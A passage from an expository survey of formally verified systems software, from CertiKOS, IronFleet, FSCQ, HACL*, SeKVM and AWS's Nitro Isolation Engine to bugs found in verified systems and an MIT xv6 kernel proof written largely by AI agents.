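3. Thread 2 cannot change a, so thread 1 finishes knowing that a = 1, whatever happened in between. By the same argument b = 1.
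4. When both have finished, n = 1 + 1 = 2.

A third thread would add one more short argument of the same kind. The version without a lock has no proof, because neither thread owns the counter when reading it.

Rust's compiler enforces a related discipline on ordinary programs. Each value has one owner, and code may hold either a single reference that can change the value or several that can only read it. Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* explains that Verus, the verifier for Rust programs, uses these checks to express ownership in its proofs. Ownership does not explain why a lock works, because threads deliberately compete for the same memory inside the lock's code. That code must be proved correct by other means.

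### A kernel for several cores

CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale University whose multicore version appeared in 2016. It lets several cores run kernel code at once, which no verified version of seL4 allows. Its developers divided it into dozens of layers. Near the bottom, they proved the locks correct, including the liveness property that a core waiting for a lock eventually gets it. The layers above can treat an operation under a lock as a single step, so most of the proof doesn't have to account for how steps on different cores interleave.

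The team proved functional correctness down to assembly code, using an adapted version of CompCert. The proof assumes that every core sees writes to memory in the same order. Real x86 processors don't guarantee this, because a core can hold its own writes in a buffer before the others see them. A proof that covers every interleaving of the cores' steps may therefore still miss something the hardware can do.

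### Lost messages and power failures

Computers in a distributed system share no memory and communicate by messages, which the network can lose, delay or duplicate. Any of the computers can also fail. Two projects published in 2015 verified programs that keep identical copies of data on several machines, so that clients see one reliable service.

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, used the solver-based language Dafny to prove a replication library and a key-value store correct. Its developers reported about 3.7 person-years of work. Each machine had to work in steps, receiving all of a step's messages before sending any. Other machines can't influence a step after it has finished receiving or detect it before it starts sending, so the proof can treat the whole step as happening at one instant. The developers proved both safety and liveness, the latter on the assumption that the network eventually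 delivers messages.

Verdi, from the University of Washington, lets a programmer prove a system correct for a well-behaved network and then apply a verified transformation that adds, for instance, message numbers to detect duplicates. Its largest proof, for Raft, a widely used protocol for agreeing on the order of commands, required 90 invariants. It showed that each command appears to take effect at a single moment between the client's request and the reply. The proof did not cover liveness, so servers that never replied would satisfy the theorem. Both projects assumed that the unproved code connecting the programs to the network was correct, but researchers later found faults in it.

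A crash can also interrupt a file system partway through an operation. To move a file, the file system removes an entry from one directory and adds an entry to another. If the power fails in between, the file is in neither directory. File systems usually protect against this with a log. The file system first writes both changes to a reserved area of the disk, then writes a mark that the log entry is complete, and only then alters the directories. After a crash, it repeats the logged changes if it finds the mark and discards them if it doesn't.

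FSCQ, built at MIT and also published in 2015, comes with a proof that this works. Each operation has a precondition, a postcondition and a crash condition, which states what the disk may contain if the machine stops partway. Power can fail again during recovery, so the proof must also show that recovery can be interrupted safely. The theorem is that after recovery each operation has either happened completely or not at all. FSCQ handles one request at a time, so its proof does not have to combine crashes with the interleavings described above.

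### Cryptography in wide use

Cryptographic routines are short and mostly sequential, and published standards define what they compute. The arithmetic is the difficult part. The Poly1305 algorithm, which detects tampering with messages, works on 130-bit numbers. Programmers split each number across several machine words, leave a few spare bits in each, and delay carrying from one word to the next for as long as they think is safe. If they wait too long, a word overflows, perhaps only for inputs so rare that random tests would never produce one.

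Researchers at Inria and Microsoft wrote the library HACL* in the language F* and proved that its routines match the standards, never misuse memory, and never let a secret determine a branch or a memory address. The last property comes from giving secret numbers a special type. Code can add, multiply and mask numbers of this type but cannot use them in a branch or as a position in an array, so F* would reject the password checker that stops at the first wrong letter.

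Firefox has used code from HACL* since 2017. EverCrypt combines HACL*'s C code with assembly code proved against the same specifications, and can switch to the faster assembly version on processors that support it without changing the results. The EverCrypt paper reports speeds that matched or exceeded those of the best unverified code. Parts of EverCrypt run in Firefox and the Linux kernel.

The C routines still depend on a C compiler, and an optimising compiler may turn a constant-time calculation back into a branch. Researchers have since found faults in other verified cryptographic libraries.

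### SeKVM: a small core inside Linux

A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines (VMs), each with its own operating system. Cloud providers rent the VMs to customers who have no reason to trust one another. KVM, a common hypervisor, is part of Linux, so a bug almost anywhere in the Linux kernel can expose every VM on the machine.

In 2021 researchers at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a modified version of the KVM hypervisor. They moved the code that isolates virtual machines (VMs) into a core of about 3,800 lines, gave it higher privileges than the rest of Linux, and proved that the core keeps each VM's data confidential and intact. Columbia Engineering quoted Jason Nieh, one of the project's leaders, calling this the first proof that a "real-world multiprocessor software system" is correct and secure. The university's announcement, which Eurasia Review reprinted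 as *The First Hacker-Resistant Cloud Software System*, describes the change to KVM as modest.

Nearly all of Linux remains unproved, but the proof shows that even a compromised Linux can't read or alter a VM's memory, because the core blocks its access. Linux can still stop running the VM, so the proof doesn't guarantee customers that their VMs will stay available.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

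Amazon Web Services (AWS) later used the same division in a commercial hypervisor. On 10 June 2026, it released the first cloud machines with its Graviton5 processor (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd*). On these machines, a program called the Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' VMs apart. The engine is the first formally verified hypervisor that a commercial cloud has deployed, according to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. That claim is easier to defend than Saidi's description of the engine in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", because SeKVM was earlier.

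The Nitro Hypervisor, which dates from 2017 and also contains device drivers and business logic, was not designed to be verified. AWS therefore wrote the isolation code from scratch as a separation kernel, a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a component that enforces boundaries but does not set them. The older hypervisor still decides which VMs to create, how much memory they get and when they run, but it no longer runs with privileges. To access a VM's memory or registers, it must make a hypercall, a request that the engine checks before acting.

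Most of the isolation depends on address translation. A VM's operating system translates its programs' addresses into ones it treats as physical, and the processor then translates those into real physical addresses. Mulligan (2025) explained in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS's announcement to researchers, that the engine controls the tables for the second translation. If no entry in one VM's tables leads to another VM's memory, the first VM has no address it can use to read that memory.

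AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that omits features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which function to call. The team defined μRust's meaning in Isabelle/HOL and wrote a precondition and a postcondition in separation logic for each function. They then computed each function's weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the function finishes and satisfies its postcondition, and proved that the stated precondition implies it. For x + y, the weakest precondition is that the sum does not overflow, so Bentley's binary search would fail at this step.

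### What AWS proved

Functional correctness here means that each verified operation always finishes and does what its specification requires, which also rules out run-time errors and memory faults. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that calls the engine to switch itself on. It must already be on to make the call, so the engine returns the error code AlreadyOn. The formal specification is long, partly because it also requires the rest of the system's state to stay the same. Without that requirement, an engine could return the right code, corrupt another virtual machine's memory and still satisfy the specification.

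For confidentiality, the team proved a form of noninterference, which means that if an observer can't tell two states apart before a step, the observer can't tell them apart afterwards. For example, two machines might both have 0 in a public register, while a private register contains 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. An observer who sees only the public register can't distinguish them. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one is 1, the public registers differ and the observer learns the private value.

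The same test explains why the engine must erase memory before reusing it. If two states differed only in what a previous customer left on a page, the next customer could tell them apart by reading that page. A VM also has to reveal some things deliberately, so the theorem permits a stated list of disclosures. Readers must check that list to know how much the theorem guarantees. PLDI, the programming-languages conference where AWS gave a tutorial on the proof, likewise describes confidentiality as relative to a definition of the observer.

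Integrity means that operations on one VM leave the private state of every other VM unchanged. The team proved the two security properties on a simpler specification, in which each hypercall is one indivisible step, and used refinement to connect this specification to the detailed one.

The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines of Isabelle in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that a laptop checked a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour. The same post attributes much of that length to specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties. AWS's accounts don't give the size of the Rust code or the number of person-years.

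### What lies outside the Nitro proofs

According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a theorem-proving conference in 2026, the proofs so far cover the main hypercalls for managing VMs, power management, various utilities and part of the code that handles memory faults and similar exceptions. They do not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Devices matter to isolation because many can write directly to memory without going through the kernel, which is also a problem for seL4. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor is also unproved, though the engine is meant to protect customers' data from it.

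According to Saidi, AWS assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware, among other things, are correct. The theorem is about source code, so Nitro lacks the check of the compiled binary that seL4 has on some processors. The proof also assumes that the definition of μRust matches what the compiler does. AWS tests the real system against executable code generated from its specifications, which gives evidence that the model is accurate but does not prove it.

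Concurrency matters because a Graviton5 has 192 cores. Mulligan reports that AWS proved the engine's locks and barriers with two other tools, Iris (a framework for concurrent separation logic) and Verus. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) also mentions the use of Verus on key components. Amazon Science has promised a later account of how the team reasons about concurrent code. Until AWS publishes it, outsiders can't judge how closely the results from the different tools fit together. VIPER's verification had this kind of gap between descriptions in two languages.

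To protect against side channels such as the timing of a shared cache, AWS relies at least partly on how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that customers with fixed-performance machines get processor cores to themselves. The noninterference theorem can rule out such a channel only if the observer defined in the theorem can measure the channel.

All these accounts come from AWS or its employees. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the wider Nitro System in 2023, before the engine's release, as Wilson (2026) notes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

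| System | Code | Proof | Property | Level | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | 95,000 lines | Functional correctness on several cores | Assembly | Assembler, boot code, memory model, hardware |
| IronFleet | 5,100 lines | 39,000 lines | Safety and liveness of two distributed systems | Source | Dafny, Z3, compiler, operating system, network model |
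| Verdi (Raft) | Functions in Rocq, translated to OCaml | 50,000 lines | Consistent replies to clients, without liveness | Source | Translation, OCaml, network code and model |
| FSCQ | 31,000 lines, code and proof together | (included) | Functional correctness, including after crashes | Source | Translation to Haskell, Linux, disk model |
| HACL* | 7,000 lines of C | 23,000 lines of F*, including code | Correct results, memory safety, no branching on secrets | Source | F*, Z3, translation to C, C compiler |
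| EverCrypt | 29,000 lines of C, 14,000 of assembly | 124,000 lines, including code | As HACL* | Source; assembly for some routines | As HACL*, plus the instruction-set model |
| SeKVM | 3,800 lines (core) | 24,000 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of VMs | Source | Compiler, boot code, hardware |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | No figure | 330,000 lines, including models | Functional correctness, confidentiality, integrity | Source | Rust compiler, hardware, unproved parts of the engine |

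### Proof-to-code ratios

Papers on verified systems often divide lines of proof by lines of code and present a lower ratio as progress. Heiser, of the seL4 project, criticized this practice in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog Microkerneldude. His example is a function that sorts a list of integers. If the specification requires only that the result have the same length as the input and be in ascending order, a function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If every number in the result must also occur in the input, a function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. The same code needs a longer proof for each stronger specification, so the weakest theorem gives the lowest ratio.

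Heiser collected fuller figures for four systems. One is Ironclad, which Microsoft developed before IronFleet. Its developers used an automatic solver, while the other three teams used proof assistants.

| System | Code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 34 |
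| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

Heiser's figure for seL4 is below the usual 200,000 lines because he counts only handwritten proofs. CertiKOS needed less proof than seL4 per line of code, but twice as much per line of specification. Heiser has a stake in how seL4 compares, but the sorting example doesn't depend on that.

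His objection applies equally to Amazon Science's statement that the Nitro proof is "comparable in scale to seL4". The 330,000 lines include models and specifications as well as proofs, and the component they describe has a narrower function than seL4.

### How proof grows with the specification

Heiser considers even proof per line of specification misleading, because a ratio is a fair comparison only if the two quantities grow in proportion. As evidence that proof grows quadratically, he cites a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues of about 15,000 lemmas, most from seL4 and the rest from two other large Isabelle projects. They measured the size of each statement by the number of definitions needed to express it, and found that proof length rose roughly with the square of that number. Heiser finds this intuitive, because the work of proving that code preserves an invariant depends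 on how much state can affect the code and how much other code can affect that state, and both grow with the system.

A quadratic formula based on seL4 comes close to predicting the length of SeKVM's proof but not CertiKOS's. The formula assumes that proof length is proportional to the square of the specification's length, and it takes the constant from seL4's figures. It predicts about 20,000 lines for SeKVM, whose proof took 24,000. For CertiKOS it predicts about 13,500 lines, but the proof took 95,000, seven times as many.

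The study gives no reason to expect better. Its data came from lemmas in finished Isabelle proofs, so its results may not apply to whole systems proved by other teams with other tools. Proofs that rely on solvers may follow a different curve. The sizes of the statements were also known only because the proofs were complete. A manager needs the estimate before anyone has found the invariants, and on seL4 finding them accounted for most of the work on the design. Klein and colleagues, including Matichuk, wrote that the correlations were "not final results yet for an estimation model", though they thought such a model might exist.

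The square law may explain why designers of later systems tried so hard to divide them up. If proving a specification of size S takes S² units of effort, proving k independent parts of size S/k takes k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so four parts would take a quarter of the effort. The real reduction is smaller, because each part needs its own specification and somebody must prove that the parts work together. Wilson reports that AWS proved the Nitro engine's modules separately and then combined the results.

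## Faults found in verified systems, from 2011

A verified system can fail even though its theorem is true, if the failure involves something the theorem does not cover. It can also fail because the theorem is false and the tools accepted a bad proof. Two groups of researchers have searched verified systems for faults and recorded where the faults were.

### Two searches

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers with random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method doesn't require knowing the correct checksum in advance, but the C standard must give each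 program only one meaning. Csmith therefore avoids 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as signed overflow, and makes sure that the result never depends on 52 choices the standard leaves to the compiler.

In three years the group reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Some makers of safety-critical software turned off optimisation, but this was only a partial defence, because 11 of the wrong-code bugs in gcc and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, appeared even without it.

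The group spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with Csmith. They found six wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end, two bugs caused by its model of the processor, and a handful of crashes. They found no wrong-code errors in its proved passes, although every other compiler they tested had such errors in the corresponding stages. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

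Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified store that keeps copies of data on several machines. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a test tool duplicated messages, reordered them and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
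|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interface to the network, disk and operating system | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation of the protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Faults in the specification

If a client of IronFleet's replication library gets no reply, it sends its request again. The server has to recognise the repeat, or a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code recognised repeats, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the check off, and the altered program still passed verification. The theorem was true of both versions, but it guaranteed less than most users would expect. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard the guarantee as part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

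The fault in Chapar's specification was a simple mistake in an example program. In the example, a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it checked for the post, which it had already found, so the check could never fail.

The best-known case of this kind concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a session key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved by hand that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack that let them decrypt traffic anyway:

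1. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and starts numbering its packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

Wi-Fi encrypts a packet p by XORing it with a stream of bits k, computed from the key and the packet's number, to give p ⊕ k. Two packets with the same number under the same key therefore use the same k. An attacker can XOR the encrypted packets p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k to cancel k and obtain p₁ ⊕ p₂. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet, they can then compute the contents of the other.

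The 2005 theorem remained true, because the key stayed secret throughout the attack. Its model had no step in which a device installs a key, so it could not represent a device installing the same key twice. Manufacturers changed their software so that a device no longer reinstalls a key it is already using. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked analysis of a more detailed model, which included the packet numbers and the repeated messages, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

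seL4 has a gap at the same level, though here the problem is a missing proof. Programmers who use the kernel rely on its reference manual, but nobody has proved that the abstract specification does what the manual describes. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that a recent proof about the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, had to assume that the kernel's calls behave as expected. Calls that wait are the hardest to prove. A program that asks for a signal may enter the kernel and go to sleep, and it wakes only when another program sends one. Any number of unrelated calls and interrupts can come in between, and the proof has to show that none of them disturbs the result. Sison knew of no earlier kernel verification that had done this for calls that wait on another program. By July 2026 his group had nearly finished the proofs for a few cases.

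### Faults in the model of the machine

The two CompCert bugs outside the front end came from its model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, the compiler produced a single instruction containing the number −44,432. The real instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which cannot be lower than −32,768. CompCert's model omitted this limit, so the theorem was true in the model even though the instruction did not exist on the real processor. The damage was small because the assembler rejected the instruction, so the program could not be run.

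One of the Verdi bugs arose in code generated from a proved function. When a machine falls behind, the leader lists the commands it has missed, using a function that calls itself once for each command. Each call uses stack memory, which is unlimited in Rocq's logic but not in a computer. With more than 500,000 commands to list, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The machine that had fallen behind could then crash the next leader in the same way. Bentley's proof of binary search had similarly assumed unlimited integers. Verdi's theorem did not cover liveness, so a crash did not contradict it.

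### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way fast processors work ahead. If a processor has to wait for a value from memory before it can decide a branch, it guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and goes back.

Suppose a program holds an array and a secret byte stored somewhere after it. The program checks that a position supplied by the user is inside the array, reads the byte there, and uses that byte to choose one of 256 entries in a table. Spectre can obtain the secret as follows:

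1. The attacker supplies valid positions many times, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies the position of the secret. While the processor waits for the array's length, it guesses that the position is valid, reads the secret, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table.
3. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards everything it computed, but entry 83 is still in the cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data.
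4. The attacker times a read of each table entry, or measures the cache indirectly if the table is out of reach. Entry 83 comes back faster than the others, so the secret is 83.

The program is functionally correct, since it never returns anything from outside the array. Meltdown let a program read the kernel's memory directly on many Intel processors, without needing the processor to guess wrongly while running another program. When the program tried to read that memory, the processor passed the value to the next few instructions before it blocked the read. Those instructions left a trace in the cache, as in Spectre. Operating-system developers responded by removing most of the kernel's memory from the address tables that ordinary programs use.

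The usual instruction-set models describe the contents of registers and memory after each completed instruction. They omit the cache, the clock and any instructions the processor starts but abandons, so a confidentiality proof based on such a model covers only what an observer could learn from registers and memory. The attacks therefore did not refute the confidentiality proofs for seL4, which do not cover what a real attacker can learn by measuring time.

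### Time protection for seL4

Even without speculation, one program can signal to another through the cache. If one program fills the cache with its own data, the next runs more slowly because its data is gone. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should prevent such leaks just as they protect memory, and built a mechanism to do so into seL4. The kernel divides the larger caches, which are further from the processor core, so that each program has its own part. It resets the small caches and branch predictors inside the core, which cannot be divided, whenever it switches programs. The time this reset takes could also leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before it starts the next program. The processor still speculates, but other programs can no longer measure the traces. This cannot help when the attacker's code runs inside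 the same protected program as the secret.

Ge and colleagues tested the mechanism on Arm and x86 processors, and it worked as far as the hardware allowed. But those processors had no instruction to reset many of the features inside a core, and some features could not be turned off either, so certain leaks could not be closed. Sison's group at UNSW now works with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an open RISC-V design that has the missing instructions, including one that resets everything inside the core and waits until a set time.

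The time protection proof for seL4 is unfinished. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, reported in September that his group had abandoned its first approach, in which the abstract specification kept a running record of every address the kernel touched. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on nothing changing at points where the record now changed. After the group repaired the first breakages, more than 685 remained, not counting those at lower levels. The new approach instead uses the invariant that the kernel's references to its objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The group is still proving this for the abstract specification. For the C code, Liang, in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would extend to the rest.

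These proofs concern programs that are completely isolated from each other. Programs that communicate in one direction are harder to protect. If one program writes to shared memory and another only reads it, the reader can still push the writer's data out of the cache, and the writer can measure the delay. Copying the data between separate areas closes this channel but adds about 19–34% overhead per page. Sison's group is building a faster method on Cheshire, which can reset chosen parts of a shared cache, but has not yet verified it. Any resulting theorem will depend on the hardware resetting everything its designers say it resets.

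### Faults in unproved code

The first wrong-code error that Csmith exposed in CompCert involved the test −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the test is always true. The compiled program evaluated it as false because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers instead of signed ones, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. The front end introduced the mistake before the proved passes began, so those passes correctly compiled the wrong program. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between numeric types.

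The interface code in Verdi and Chapar failed in more varied ways. After every 1,000 operations, Verdi saved a complete copy of its data and emptied its log. It erased the old copy before the new one was on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands but did not check client input for them. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and later requests got the wrong answers.

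Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its interface sent messages by UDP, a protocol that may lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value. Someone could then see a reply to a message but not the message itself, which Chapar's theorem was meant to rule out. The theorem was still true, since it applied only to reliable networks.

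Nine of the eleven interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Neither Chapar nor Verdi had a proof of liveness. Fonseca and colleagues found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components. IronFleet's developers had also proved that its messages always fit in a UDP packet, whereas oversized packets could crash a Verdi server or stop it from answering.

### Faults in the tools

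All three tool bugs were in IronFleet. Two could have made the verification framework accept an incorrect program, one when it ran with incompatible libraries and the other when the operating system interrupted it with a signal. The third stopped verification from running, so it could not produce a false result. Fonseca and colleagues recommended that developers test their verifiers and design them to fail safely, so that an interrupted run never counts as a success. Proof kernels have had errors as well, but these bugs were in the software around the prover, which can misreport a result even when the kernel is correct.

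### Proved code and tested code

The compiler study gives the clearest comparison, because the same tool, Csmith, tested both proved and unproved compilers. It found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved passes in about six CPU-years of tests, but found one in each commercial compiler within hours. Part of the difference may be due to CompCert performing fewer optimisations than gcc or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for errors. Csmith also generated no floating-point arithmetic, recursion, unions or function pointers, so its results don't cover how CompCert handles them. Still, the other compilers failed most in optimisation, and CompCert's optimisations are proved.

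The evidence from distributed systems supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Fonseca and colleagues searched the protocols for mistakes for more than eight months and found none, whereas the records of mature, unverified systems contain many. But the unverified systems had been heavily used for years, giving their faults more chance to appear, while the verified ones were research prototypes. Three systems and 16 bugs are also too few to estimate how often verified software fails.

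A partly verified system can still be less reliable than a well-tested product. Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces, which happens routinely on the internet. Ordinary testing would probably have revealed the bug. Most of the bugs were in interface code and specifications that were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly takes little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It simulates bad networks and failing disks, and tests specifications by deliberately damaging the proved code. If the damaged program still passes verification, as IronFleet did without its check for repeated requests, the specification may be missing a requirement.

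## A Unix-like kernel proved with AI agents, 2026

Most of the faults found in verified systems were in code or hardware behaviour that the proofs had left out. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a kernel proof that leaves out much less. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof. The kernel is xv6, which MIT uses to teach operating systems. Both researchers work at MIT and had helped build the FSCQ file system, and Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors.

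xv6 is a small relative of Unix, the family of systems that includes Linux. It has several features that the verified versions of seL4 lack:

- The seL4 theorems apply to a single core. xv6 runs on eight cores that share data, with many separate locks.
- seL4 turns interrupts off while the kernel works. xv6 leaves them on during long operations, so a timer can stop a kernel function halfway and a different core may resume it.
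- seL4 leaves files and drivers to ordinary programs. xv6 has a file system and a disk driver inside the kernel, and the disk controller writes to memory by itself while the kernel runs.
- xv6 has to recover its files after a power failure, which can happen at any moment.

The xv6 kernel was not designed for verification. The researchers fixed its bugs and removed a few debugging aids for students that ignored locks, but made few other changes to the code they proved correct.

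### The console theorem

The top theorem covers only what an observer can see: the text a user types at the console, the text the system prints, and the power going on and off. If the user types "echo hello world", a command to print those two words, then under the theorem the system can print only "hello world" or one of a fixed list of errors, such as a message that the shell, the program that reads commands, could not start echo.

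This short statement depends on almost everything in the system. The first program has to start the shell, the shell has to create a process for echo, and the file system has to supply the right program from disk. The kernel has to manage memory and interrupts without disturbing any of this. The researchers therefore proved seven user programs correct as well as the kernel. The theorem also covers restarts. If the user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, a command that prints the file can produce only "again" or an error.

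Kaashoek and Zeldovich also give examples in which the theorem permits any output. A user who types "echo xx > /sh" overwrites the shell, and the console may then show anything, even after a restart. If a user instead runs an unverified program in a sandbox that stops it from opening files, the program can still print anything, including a fake prompt, so the output is unrestricted until the next restart.

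In both cases the kernel's own invariants still hold. To show this, the researchers proved that whatever instruction an ordinary program executes, the processor either stays within that program's memory or enters the kernel at the proper place. In doing so, they found a RISC-V instruction that lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep. This is harmless, because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but the invariant had to allow for it.

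### The exact bytes

The theorem is about two files that the build process produces, a 41 KB kernel and a 2 MB disk image. The model's memory starts with the kernel's bytes at every power-on, and its disk starts with the image's bytes at the first power-on. Nobody has to trust the compiler, the linker or the tool that makes the disk image, because if one of them had put an error into the kernel that broke an invariant, the proof would have failed.

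The proof therefore has to cover the compiler's optimizations. At one point xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of each entry. Division is slow, so the compiler gcc divides by 8, which only requires shifting the bits, and then multiplies by a 64-bit constant, which has the same effect as dividing by 45. The same method works with 8-bit numbers, where the constant is 165. Since 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1, and an 8-bit register keeps only the remainder after division by 256, multiplying by 165 undoes a multiplication by 45. For example, 90 × 165 = 14,850, which leaves a remainder of 2, the same as 90 / 45. This works only for exact multiples of 45, so the proof has to show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

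### One core at a time, all interleavings

The processor model is the Sail description of RISC-V, to which the researchers added models of shared memory, the devices and power failures. The combined model moves in steps smaller than an instruction, so one core can be halfway through translating an address while another changes the translation table and the disk copies data into memory. These steps can happen in too many different orders to list.

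The researchers' framework, MachCSL, avoids this by extending separation logic's idea of ownership from memory to the whole machine:

1. A rule for each instruction states what a core must own to execute it, such as certain registers and memory locations, and what it owns afterwards.
2. The proof of a kernel function chains these rules together as if its core ran alone. Taking a lock gives the function ownership of the shared data, as usual in separation logic.
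3. Each rule allows for any number of interrupts before the instruction. The proof of the interrupt handler must show that the interrupted function gets its registers and data back, even if it resumes on another core.
4. Devices obey the same discipline. When the kernel asks the disk to fill a buffer, the disk controller owns the buffer until the transfer ends.
5. A general theorem combines the separate proofs. If every core and device respects ownership, and the invariants hold at power-on, they hold at every step of every interleaving.

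MachCSL's rules state that the machine can safely run for ever from a given point. Hoare's notation describes what is true when a program finishes, which doesn't suit a processor because it never finishes. The proof of a function assumes that it is safe to continue from the place where the function returns, and the proof of the calling code has to show that this is true.

Combining proofs can expose conflicts between them even when each is valid on its own. xv6 had two routines for sending text to the console, one for programs and one for kernel messages. Each routine had a proof, but the proofs could not be combined because each assumed that its routine had sole ownership of the same device. The conflict revealed a real bug in which the two routines could write at the same time and overflow the device's buffer.

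The CertiKOS proof assumed that all cores see writes in the same order. In MachCSL's model, a core may still read an old value after another core has written a new one. The proof of xv6's locks must therefore show that a core taking a lock sees everything the previous holder wrote.

Power failures require similar care. Like FSCQ, xv6 uses a log, which it marks as complete by writing a header. The header's block spans two disk sectors, but the disk guarantees only that each sector is written whole or not at all, so a power failure could leave the block half written. This does no harm, because the header takes up only the first 124 bytes, all in the first sector, and recovery reads nothing else in the block. In xv6, unlike in FSCQ, several cores can be changing files when the power fails.

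### Size and effort

| | xv6 |
|---|---|
| Code | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, compiled to 8,725 instructions |
| Proof | About 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| Effort | Two researchers and their AI agents, 102 days |
| Property | Permitted console output; kernel invariants, including after power failures |
| Level | Binary |
| Still trusted | Proof checker, models of the processor, memory and devices, wording of the theorem |

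The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of kernel code, roughly nine times the usual figure for seL4, though xv6 was not necessarily nine times as hard to verify. Tools generated about 331,000 lines, including the processor model and copies of the binaries, and another 264,000 concern user programs. The kernel proof alone has about 109 lines per line of code. Agents also tend to write long proofs, and the researchers had them spell out steps that a person would leave to an automatic search, because explicit steps are faster to check. When an agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, the result was about half as long.

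The 102 days are elapsed time, including building MachCSL. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, that would be less than seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the original seL4 proof. But the seL4 team had to invent much of its method and built many of its own tools, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich knew the kernel well and could start from Iris, the Sail model and earlier work on crash safety. The subscriptions to Claude cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

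### What the researchers and the agents did

The researchers planned the framework and chose the layers of the proof and the invariants that connect them. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. Many were just instructions to finish a particular proof, and the researchers used the long ones to settle design questions. The agents, running in Claude Code, wrote the proofs and most of the detailed specifications. They were active for 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions at once. These counts are somewhat low because the software had deleted the records of about 9% of the sessions.

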